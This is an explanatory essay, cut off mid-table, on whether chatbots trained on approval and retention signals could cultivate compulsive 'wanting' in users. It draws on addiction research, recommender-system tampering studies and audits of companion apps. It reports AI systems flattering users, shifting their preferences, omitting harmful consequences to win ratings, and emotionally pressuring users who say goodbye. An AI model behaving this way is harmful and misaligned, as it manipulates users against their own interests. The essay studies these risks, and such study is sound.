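# AI systems that cultivate sensitized wanting in their own users

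## How wanting can separate from liking

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may notice after a few months that they open it more often but enjoy it less. Addiction researchers have long known this pattern from drugs, and one influential explanation distinguishes *wanting* from *liking*. Wanting is the motivational pull toward a thing, often set off by a cue such as a sight or a sound. Liking is the pleasure the thing gives once a person has it. The two normally go together, but in some addictions wanting grows while liking stays the same or falls.

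Unlike cocaine, a chatbot can change while people are using it, because its developer can keep adjusting it to whatever they approve of or come back for. If training rewards behaviour that brings people back, it may strengthen behaviour that makes them want the next conversation without making that conversation any better for them. A want that an AI system's own behaviour caused or strengthened is a *cultivated want*. It is an open question whether assistants, companion chatbots (programs that play a friend or partner) and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) can produce cultivated wants, and whether they could distinguish them from things the user values. Direct evidence from chatbots is thin and comes mainly from a month-long trial of daily conversations. Most evidence that wanting can separate from liking comes from research on drugs and laboratory animals.

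### Incentive-sensitization theory

For much of the twentieth century, the standard account of addiction was that people took a drug because it felt good, became tolerant to it, and then kept taking it to avoid withdrawal. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe several facts this account doesn't explain. People become addicted to nicotine even though it gives little pleasure, and to cocaine even though it causes only weak withdrawal. People also relapse months after detoxification, when they have no withdrawal left to escape.

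Robinson and Berridge, both psychologists at the University of Michigan, had offered their alternative three decades earlier. In *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993), they argued that addiction is mainly a disorder of wanting. Their argument relies on the mesolimbic dopamine system, the nerve fibres that carry the chemical messenger dopamine from the midbrain to areas such as the nucleus accumbens.

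Addictive drugs raise dopamine in this system. In some individuals, repeated doses with gaps between them change the system so that the same dose later releases more dopamine. Pharmacologists call this kind of increase in a drug's effect sensitization, the reverse of tolerance. In motivation, *sensitization* means a lasting increase in wanting caused by repeated exposure. The change persists for months to years after the last dose, in both rats and people.

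Whether this matters for addiction depends on what dopamine does. Robinson and Berridge proposed that it supplies *incentive salience*, a quality that makes the sight or thought of something attractive and attention-grabbing. This is wanting in the sense above. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it need not involve a conscious goal, as a passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains. On their account, more dopamine increases wanting without increasing pleasure. Most researchers in the 1980s, by contrast, thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal. If so, a sensitized drug user should enjoy the drug more and get by on less of it, which is not what happens in addiction.

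Through learning, things that regularly accompany the drug, such as a syringe or a street corner, become attractive in their own right. A sensitized system overreacts in bursts rather than all day. The bursts come when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines the drug, mostly in settings where the drug is usually available. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel little craving on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. Stress and excitement strengthen these bursts, and so does uncertainty. Rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that predicts it every time.

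Most people who try a drug do not become addicted. According to figures cited by Robinson and Berridge, 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. Genes, sex, hormones and earlier stress affect how easily a person becomes sensitized. The theory seeks to explain what goes wrong in a vulnerable minority, and it allows that other people may use drugs for company, comfort or fun.

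### Experiments that pull the two apart

A rat's facial reactions to tastes give some evidence of its pleasure. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. In *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia*, Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) used these reactions to test the theory that dopamine produces pleasure. They injected rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. The rats stopped eating and drinking, but their reactions to tastes hardly changed.

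This result was inconclusive because the animals had lost about 85% of their dopamine on average, and nobody had measured how much remained in the nucleus accumbens, so the surviving neurons might have sustained pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, therefore tried again with heavier damage. They gave the toxin to 28 rats and kept the 12 that ate nothing on their own throughout the tests, feeding them by tube. Through another tube, they ran a millilitre of sugar water or bitter quinine into each rat's mouth over a minute, filmed its face from below, and counted its movements in slow motion. They treated tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes and chin rubs as signs of dislike.

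The rats that would have starved beside a full dish reacted to sugar about as often as healthy rats did, and reacted more to a stronger solution. This held in the three rats that had lost over 99% of their dopamine in both the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring neostriatum. To test whether licking was only a brainstem reflex, which would persist regardless of what the rats felt, the experimenters paired a pleasant new taste with an injection that made the rats ill. The rats learned to gape at the taste, a change that normally depends on the forebrain.

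The most extreme claim rests on only three rats, and a finding of "no difference" is always weaker evidence than a finding of a difference. The split is also in the less relevant direction, since wanting vanished while liking stayed, and addiction requires wanting to grow.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes an experiment in which researchers put amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens of rats that pressed a lever for sugar. The rats pressed much harder while a cue for sugar was present. Between cues they pressed no more than before, so the drug had not simply made them restless or made them value sugar more in general. In another experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat met an electrified rod. Normal rats avoid such a rod after a touch or two, but these rats repeatedly returned to it and climbed a barrier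 to reach it, though nothing suggested that the shocks had become pleasant.

The best human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease and its treatment. The disease destroys dopamine neurons, and patients who take no medication for it are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or gamble compulsively. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients on them may develop strong new urges for gambling, sex, shopping or food. A smaller group of patients takes far more of the dopamine-boosting medicine levodopa than prescribed.

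Evans, Pavese and colleagues scanned eight of these compulsive users and eight other Parkinson's patients, once off the drug and once after a dose (*Compulsive drug use linked to sensitized ventral striatal dopamine transmission*, 2006). The scan tracks a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors, so less tracer binding indicates more dopamine. The dose released more dopamine in the compulsive users than in the other patients. Across patients, the size of the release correlated with how much they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they said they liked it. O'Sullivan, Wu and colleagues later scanned patients while they looked at pictures of rewards, and again those with compulsions released more dopamine than those without (*Cue-induced striatal dopamine release in Parkinson's disease-associated impulsive-compulsive behaviours*, 2011).

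This is close to what the theory predicts, though with so few patients, a real link to liking could easily have gone undetected. Also, unlike conversation, the patients' medicine acts directly on dopamine.

The evidence from ordinary drinkers is less clear. King, Vena and colleagues gave people alcohol in a laboratory and retested them over ten years (*Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder*, 2021). By the end, 21% had an alcohol use disorder, and wanting had risen among those with the most symptoms. Robinson and Berridge cite the study as a case of wanting that grew while liking stayed high and stable. But the feeling of stimulation also rose, and *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans* (2021), an editorial on the study, stresses that alcohol's rewarding effects did not wane. The study therefore supports the claim that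 wanting grows, but not the idea that drinkers who develop the disorder come to enjoy alcohol less, and the gap between wanting and liking may be narrower than Robinson and Berridge's review implies.

All the human studies rely on people's reports, which can be wrong. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but kept pressing the one for cocaine. Robinson and Berridge had already warned that people may not be able to tell wanting from liking by introspection, since someone who no longer wants a thing may conclude that they don't like it. It seems just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude that you must enjoy an app because you keep opening it.

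### Tolerance, habit, withdrawal and attachment

The person who opens a chatbot more and enjoys it less fits the theory. They also fit several duller explanations.

Tolerance is the hardest of these to distinguish from sensitized wanting, because it predicts the same two facts. If each conversation pleases less than the last, a user may have more of them to get the same total pleasure. The user is then making up for lost enjoyment, and their wanting has not been sensitized. A long break can help tell the two apart. In rats, tolerance to cocaine fades within weeks, and the sensitization it had masked then reappears. After a long break, therefore, a user whose extra visits came from tolerance should enjoy the conversations as they once did and be satisfied with their old level of use, while a sensitized user should still want the conversations as strongly as before.

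A habit, in its oldest sense, is an action that a situation triggers while attention is elsewhere. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie recalled telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, until the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Much phone use probably looks like this. But obstacles easily disrupt habits, and people with addictions are ingenious at getting around obstacles. They find money, find a seller and negotiate, often solving a new problem each day, which is hard to explain as an automatic routine. Opening an app absentmindedly is therefore weak evidence of sensitized wanting, and getting around a block that the user set themselves is better evidence.

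Withdrawal relief means using a thing to end the distress that its absence causes. Robinson and Berridge accept that many addicted people do this, and think withdrawal may intensify wanting while it lasts. But withdrawal usually passes in days or weeks, and relapse can come long after. A lonely person who opens a chatbot to feel less lonely is also seeking relief, but not from withdrawal, because the loneliness was there before the chatbot.

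The theory does not cover ordinary attachment. It is normal to miss friends, think of them at odd moments and feel drawn to the phone when a friend's name appears. In a good friendship, that pull comes with enjoyment, or at least with a judgement that the friend matters. A rise in wanting is not enough on its own to distinguish attachment from sensitization.

### What a person values

*Valuing* is a person's considered judgement that a thing is worth having or doing. It can differ from both wanting and liking. Someone may value a language course without enjoying it or feeling drawn to it. A smoker who sincerely wishes to quit feels a strong pull toward cigarettes, and may enjoy them, but judges them not worth it.

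Robinson and Berridge draw a slightly different contrast. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, they distinguish cue-driven "wanting" from ordinary desire, which has a goal the person can state. Having a stated goal is closer to valuing, but it isn't the same, because people can state many goals that they would disown after thinking about them.

A chatbot user's falling enjoyment does not by itself show that anything is wrong. The user might be preparing for an exam and be right to continue even though every session is boring. The problem the theory describes begins when the urge to keep talking is stronger than both the pleasure and the user's own view of the conversations' worth would justify.

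### Who disputes the theory

The 2024 review defends the theory and was written by the people who proposed it. That is a reason to read it with caution, but some of its replies are strong.

Vanderschuren and Pierce (2010), in *Sensitization processes in drug addiction*, raised an objection that would have been fatal if unanswered. They argued that rats with access to cocaine for six or more hours a day behave most like addicts but do not show the extra activity and extra dopamine release that define sensitization. Robinson and Berridge answer that the rats were tested too early, and that both signs appear thirty days after the last dose, when tolerance has worn off. They add that rats on a schedule of binges and pauses, which is closer to how people take cocaine, sensitize more strongly than rats with continuous access. This is a very strong reply because it rests on new experiments.

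George Koob and colleagues hold that distress drives established addiction and that sensitization matters mainly at the start. Nora Volkow and others have defended a related view, that addicted brains have too little dopamine activity, citing a loss of dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge reply that drug cues still set off exaggerated brain responses after decades of use, and that receptor loss may result from heavy drug taking. They also suspect that a bare scanning room with no drug cues suppresses the reaction researchers are looking for. They may be right, but this explanation also makes it easier to dismiss low readings.

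The philosopher Hanna Pickard objects that pleasure in drugs often does not decline. Robinson and Berridge largely agree with her. They write that the theory requires only that wanting outgrow liking, and they take some of the blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. If liking may fall or hold steady, a drop in enjoyment is neither necessary for sensitization nor proof of it, so a good test has to measure both wanting and liking in the same people over time.

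Pickard and others also deny that addiction is compulsive, because addicted people respond to incentives and often choose when to use. Robinson and Berridge reply that a starving person can refuse food many times and still face a temptation that few could resist every time.

For chatbots, the largest gap in the evidence is between drugs and conversation. The theory was about drugs, and the researchers who proposed it extended it to behaviour only later, after scans showed that gambling cues provoke exaggerated responses in compulsive gamblers. They now think that vulnerable people may sensitize to an activity without taking a drug. Such scans compare people who already have the problem with people who don't, so they cannot show that the activity caused the difference. Extending the theory from gambling to conversation is so far only an analogy.

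### How chatbots learn from feedback

The analogy is worth pursuing because of how developers build these systems. A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned to continue text by predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing. This training makes it fluent but not helpful, so developers then adjust it with feedback.

The commonest kind is an *approval signal*, feedback on a particular answer such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers. People cannot judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers usually train a second model to stand in for them. This *reward model* learns to predict a score, such as approval, and its predictions then serve to train the chatbot or to select among its answers. In the standard version each answer gets a score *r*, and the reward model learns scores that make people's recorded choices likely under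 the rule

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

People should be equally likely to choose either answer when the scores are equal, and should choose A about 73% of the time when it leads by one point. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. A simpler method is to have the chatbot write several answers and show the user the highest-scoring one.

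The score in this procedure can measure something other than approval. A company's logs also contain *continuation signals*, which record that the user kept the current conversation going, and *return signals*, which record that the user came back on a later day (the industry calls this retention). A developer can train a reward model on either signal. Without training on them, the developer can also release two versions of a chatbot to different users and keep the version that does better on these signals.

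These signals differ in how closely they track wanting, liking and valuing. A thumbs-up comes just after an answer and probably reflects some liking, along with other things such as agreement or politeness. Wanting can bring a user back even without pleasure. The log shows the same entry for a user who returned because the last conversation was good and for one who did not much enjoy it but returned anyway.

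## How a system that learns from its users can change what they want

Developers use these logs to decide how a chatbot will behave next, and this process could make users want the chatbot more. Suppose a companion chatbot sometimes breaks off the evening's conversation in the middle of a story. The next day, some users wonder how the story ends and feel a pull to open the app. More of them come back, and because training rewards return visits, the next round makes the chatbot break off more stories. Users of the new version already want it more than they did a month earlier, and their visits supply the data for the following round.

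In this feedback loop, the system acts, the user's motivation changes, the changed user produces new data, and the developer trains or selects the system on those data. Most of this is routine engineering. The change in motivation is the doubtful step, because the case for it in conversational systems still rests on an analogy with drugs.

A chatbot can learn to increase its users' wanting even if it has no plan to hook anyone and its developer only wants a product that people like. It is enough that its answers vary, some of them raise wanting, the extra wanting shows up in the data, and training makes those answers more common. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts a person sees. A company that chooses a recommender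 also chooses, knowingly or not, how it will affect users' preferences. The usual measures of engagement don't account for these effects, so a system could completely change someone's tastes and still score well as long as that person stayed engaged.

### Three routes from the user to the system

One episode at OpenAI involved all the main routes by which users' behaviour influences a chatbot. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

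The first route is reward in training. An OpenAI update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This kind of training changes the model itself, so a habit that pleases some users can appear in its conversations with everyone.

OpenAI also uses user behaviour to choose which model to launch. In an A/B test, it gives a candidate to a small number of users and compares their ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. The April candidate did well, and although some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. According to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users were also more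 likely to return daily to the version that stood out in the tests, though the engineers had varied their candidates to improve things like science, coding and intuition. How often users return can therefore shape a product even if no one trains a model on it, though some companies do that too.

The third route is per-user memory. The software stores notes on past conversations and gives them to the model when the next one starts. This changes how the model treats that user without retraining it. If the notes record that someone warmed to a nickname, the model uses it again the next day. OpenAI reported that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users might accidentally train a model, through their feedback,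 to behave harmfully only toward people with their own profile.

A trial at Google DeepMind suggests that a chatbot's memory may affect how people see it less than repeated use does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of all the earlier conversations, the second group's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third group's kept nothing from one day to the next. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. The trial could not show whether memory brings people back, because the researchers paid participants to attend and excluded anyone who missed a day.

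The OpenAI episode shows that the routes exist in a real product, but the evidence has a similar gap because the company's account contains no measurements of users' wanting and liking over time.

### Two invented assistants

A small calculation shows how the choice of measure can decide which assistant a company keeps. All the numbers in it are invented. Let liking, *L*, run from 0 to 20, let *W* stand for wanting, and let the chance that a user returns be

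P(return) = 0.1 + 0.05L + 0.02W.

A plain assistant keeps its users' liking at 6 and their wanting at 0, so their chance of returning is always 0.40. A hooking assistant is more enjoyable at first, but its users like it less and want it more with each session. After *n* sessions, for *n* from 0 to 20, liking is L = 8 − 0.2n and wanting is W = n. If users rate each session by how much they liked it, the two assistants compare as follows.

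| Measure | Plain assistant | Hooking assistant | Which wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating at the start (n = 0) | 6 | 8 | Hooking |
| Rating averaged over the whole period | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Rating at the end (n = 20) | 6 | 4 | Plain |
| Chance of return at the start | 0.40 | 0.50 | Hooking |
| Chance of return at the end | 0.40 | 0.70 | Hooking |

Only the late ratings favour the plain assistant, so a company that tests for a week sees the early ratings and launches the hooking one. If it waits and averages all the ratings, it sees no difference and will probably choose by how often users return. OpenAI admitted to something like the first mistake in the statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

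By the last session, the hooking assistant's return rate is 0.70, of which 0.10 is the base rate, 0.20 comes from liking and 0.40 comes from wanting. Without the wanting, its users would come back 30% of the time, less often than the plain assistant's users. A developer who sees only the 0.70 can't tell how much of it comes from wanting. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) reaches a similar result with a model of a person who has an impulsive side and a reflective side. When a platform changes its content and engagement rises, the reflective side may be better off, or the impulsive side may be making more of the decisions. It is hard to tell which has happened, even with detailed A/B tests of behaviour.

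The outcome depends on how strongly wanting drives return. Each session with the hooking assistant lowers the chance of return by 0.01 through lost liking and raises it by 0.02 through added wanting. If the weight on wanting were 0.01, the chance of return would stay at 0.50. If it were below 0.005, the plain assistant would be ahead by the twentieth session. The example doesn't show what the weight is for real people.

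It also makes success easy for the hooking assistant, which users like better from the start. Training that optimised only for the next rating would already favour it. A harder case is a behaviour that loses some approval now and gains more only once the user has changed. Theorists were studying that case in recommender systems before ChatGPT existed.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

A program that predicts which articles people will click can improve its results either by getting better at predicting or by changing its audience until the audience is easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the second way *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A news site might change who its users are by driving moderate readers away, or it might change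 what a given reader is interested in, which is what happens when it cultivates a want.

Such a shift can be good. A collision alarm that works well changes its own data by making drivers crash less. Krueger and colleagues asked when a learning method would exploit a shift that its designers never meant it to use. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the method learns as though the incentive were absent, for instance because the method gets no feedback on the delayed effects of its actions. Changing the method can reveal the incentive even if the scoring rule stays the same.

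One experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. The designers wanted a short-sighted agent that cares only about the current turn, so it should always defect. With ordinary training, it did. The experimenters then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. The agents now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent copying. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the outer loop favored learners that scored well over more than one turn.

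Next they built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender put an article on top, that type of reader became more interested in its topic, and readers used the site more or less depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict clicks. With the outer loop selecting for accuracy, it became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Among learners with the same accuracy, the outer loop increased drift only when accuracy was above about 60%. Among weaker learners, it reduced drift.

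A company's launch tests could act as an outer loop of this kind. Engineers might train each version only on approval of single answers, which hides any incentive to build up users' wanting over weeks. If the company then keeps the version whose users return most, it selects for the delayed effects that were left out of training. This is an inference from a toy experiment at a very different scale. The prisoner's dilemma agents went wrong most often in populations of hundreds or more with constant copying, whereas OpenAI tested a handful of candidates in April 2025 and had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Selection that weak may detect a large effect on how often users return but would probably miss a subtle one.

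Readers' interests drift on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site because the researchers wrote a rule that showing a topic raises interest in it. They call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality, and their results held only under certain settings, including one in which the mix of readers changed faster than readers' interests. They also tried rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from the users it had changed. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but failed on the news site.

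### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders that plan ahead using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender changes a user's preferences or opinions to get more engagement later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans base their argument on a causal diagram. A recommendation directly affects the user's next click, as the designers intend. It also affects the user's hidden interests, which affect later clicks and so later reward. A program that can get more reward by changing those interests may learn to do so. This changes the user but not how clicks are counted or rewarded, so Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that remedies other researchers had proposed for programs that corrupt their own reward function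 don't carry over easily.

They also give a strict test, under which a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations didn't change users' preferences. The test is clear in principle but hard to apply to a real product, because such a world can exist only in a simulation.

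In one simulation, a recommender showed each of five users 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Drawing on studies of polarisation on social media, the experimenters added a rule that seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

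With the two left-leaning users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the run learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which hardened their views. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. With the centrist, whose tastes it could not usefully change, it recommended what that user already liked. It used the same strategy with users it had not encountered in training.

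A much simpler program, which recommended at random for the first third of the run and then stuck with whatever had worked best, earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the tampering strategy even though a safer one earned nearly as much. A more hopeful reading is that where tampering gains so little, a small penalty might be enough to stop it.

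### Short-sighted systems and shared drift

Simulations by Carroll and colleagues suggest that making recommenders short-sighted is only a partial fix for the tampering strategy, which gives up clicks early to gain more later. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed simulated users' preferences toward a single spot, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The researchers proposed formal objectives that penalise such shifts, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

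Chatbots and image generators add a complication, because they produce new material instead of choosing from a stock. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes language models that learn from people's preferences while also influencing them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, turned a loop of this kind into mathematics. In each round the model offers several outputs, the user tends to pick the one closest to their current preference, and the developer retrains the model on the picks. The user's preference *w* then moves toward the average of what the model now produces:

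w_new = (1 − β) · w_old + β · (average features of the model's output).

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly people adapt. Wei and colleagues prove that if the developer retrains only on the outputs users pick, and one output starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the user's preference, the model ends up producing only that output and the user's preference settles on it. If the developer mixes enough fixed outside data into every round, the system instead reaches a single stable state that depends on the outside data and the users, but not on where the system started.

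The locked-in user is an odd fit for a question about addiction, though, because their taste matches the model's output perfectly and they give it the highest possible score. None of these models represents wanting and liking separately. They show that a learning system can change people's preferences, and sometimes benefit from doing so, but they can't produce a user who wants more and enjoys less. In the example of the two invented assistants, wanting and liking are separate only by assumption.

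### What simulated users leave out

In most of these studies the experimenter writes the rule by which users change, so the results can show that the rule is enough to produce the simulated result, but not that real people change that way. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, defend this use of simulation with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a town.

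Winecoff and colleagues also found that such results can be fragile. They tried to reproduce a simulation of whether recommenders make people behave more alike, which compared each user with the most similar other user. The original study judged similarity by the algorithm's estimates of people's tastes. They at first used the true tastes, a reasonable choice that changed one line of code among hundreds. Every recommender in the original study made behaviour more alike than an ideal one would, but some made it less alike after this change.

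Newer studies use language models to play the users. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from these simulated users. In one set-up, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead. The whole loop took two exchanges, in which the chatbot changed what the user did and was rewarded for the change. The researchers call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much, so the experiments can't show how a want builds over weeks.

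Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people playing the same airline and shop customers in 165 tasks. On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, the best model scored 76.0, while people measured against other people scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative, seldom pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, and gave more positive feedback than people did. Customer service differs greatly from companionship, and the people were playing roles too. But if simulated users of companion chatbots have the same bias, they would keep giving good ratings after real users had stopped enjoying themselves. That would affect late ratings, the only measure on which the plain assistant won.

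## Which chatbot behaviours could act as cues and rewards

A real chatbot, unlike the invented hooking assistant, would have to make its users want it more through particular things it writes or sends. If conversation can sensitize people the way drugs do in Robinson and Berridge's theory, the process should involve a reward, a cue that regularly precedes it, many repetitions, some uncertainty about whether the reward will come, and a susceptible person. Chatbots can plausibly supply most of these, but researchers have run experiments on only a few of the relevant behaviours. The evidence for the rest comes from users' own reports.

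Two groups of users have described their attachment in detail. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who reported being addicted to a chatbot. Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington interviewed 16 people who had dated a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Each interview lasted about an hour, and 13 of the 16 people also shared parts of their chat logs. Chen and Hiniker published two papers on these interviews in September 2026. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* covers how companion chatbots retain users, and *The Arc of Artificial Romance* covers how the relationships begin, deepen and end. Because both papers draw on the same 16 people, neither independently confirms the other.

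### Rewards and the cues that announce them

The most obvious reward is approval. One woman told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it answered that backing away was "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and to ask for its judgement more often. She also took it as a sign of real care when the companion brought up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier. Shen and colleagues found similar stories on Reddit, but they coded agreeableness as a contributing feature in only 13 of their 334 entries.

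Growing intimacy is another candidate. One companion ended an essay for a user by thanking "my human partner", and their romance began there. Another more or less proposed marriage during a role-played trip to a playground. Such escalation could keep conversations from going stale, in which case it would support liking as well as wanting.

The closest thing to a drug cue is a push notification, which arrives before the reward and often while the user is busy with something else. While one woman was visiting her human boyfriend, her AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. Shen and Dongwook Yoon also list notifications among the possibly addictive features they drew from earlier literature in a 2025 paper, which Tech Policy Press covered in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*. Cues can also arise without the company sending anything.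 Another woman had to shut her phone in a drawer while she studied because she kept thinking about texting her companion. The phone itself may have become a cue, though people who miss a friend also keep thinking about texting them.

### Repetition and uncertainty

A chatbot can easily supply repetition because it is always available and takes little effort to use. Chen and Hiniker's participants said their companions ended nearly every turn with a question. When one man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, the chat might have ended there, but the companion asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief" and offered to go on sweet-talking him. One woman's chats grew from about two hours a day to the whole day. Another texted her companion every night after she finished studying, until she fell asleep. Rats sensitize more to cocaine when they take it in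 binges. If the same is true of conversation, the nightly habit might be riskier than chatting all day, but nobody has tested this.

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) includes many of these behaviours in its list of 37 dark patterns, which are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. Among them are prolonging conversations, turning use into a game, and behaving unpredictably. Joshi and colleagues built the list from research on other technologies and describe the effects on chatbot users as hypothetical. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), roughly half of the conversations with 14 models in a benchmark called DarkBench contained dark patterns, though that figure covers manipulation in general, not only attempts to prolong use.

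Uncertainty is the ingredient chatbots supply least clearly. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a different reply each time. Shen and Yoon compared this to a slot machine, but a gambler doesn't know whether the next pull will pay anything, whereas a user whose companion is always kind gets a reward nearly every time and is uncertain only about the wording. In a later study, Shen and colleagues write that the positivity that holds attached users is predictable.

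A few of Chen and Hiniker's participants did face uncertainty. One woman's companion got angry during arguments and blocked her, and she had to work to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she had to pay for more. Another woman's companion kept asking whether she truly loved it and refused to believe her when she swore that she did. Warmth that goes away and may not return is much closer to the cue that is followed by a reward half the time. It is unknown whether these women wanted their companions more because of it.

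### Who might be susceptible

Loneliness comes up in 23 of the Reddit entries and throughout the interviews, along with exam stress, unsupportive families and trouble with human partners. Another 22 entries describe maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. Everyone in both studies was already attached to a chatbot, so neither study can show that lonely people become attached more easily than others.

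Loneliness and stress also give people a reason to seek relief. One man who used a companion chatbot during his exams found he no longer needed it once they were over. A woman who started using one after a break-up with a human boyfriend deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Sensitized wanting should outlast the original reason for use, but in these two people their wanting apparently didn't.

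### What companions reply to a goodbye

A month-long trial tested relationship-seeking behaviour, such as warmth and claims of feeling, and the Google DeepMind trial varied memory. Among other behaviours, the reply to a goodbye has the best experimental support. Some users of companion apps say goodbye before they leave, and the chatbot can answer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

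The researchers then audited six companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and marked those that used emotion to keep the user from leaving. These made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and the average for all six is 31%. De Freitas and colleagues call these "real farewells", although the user was simulated. Every conversation was also new and very short, so the audit doesn't show what a companion writes to someone who has used it for a year.

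To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie. Each participant had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

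| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
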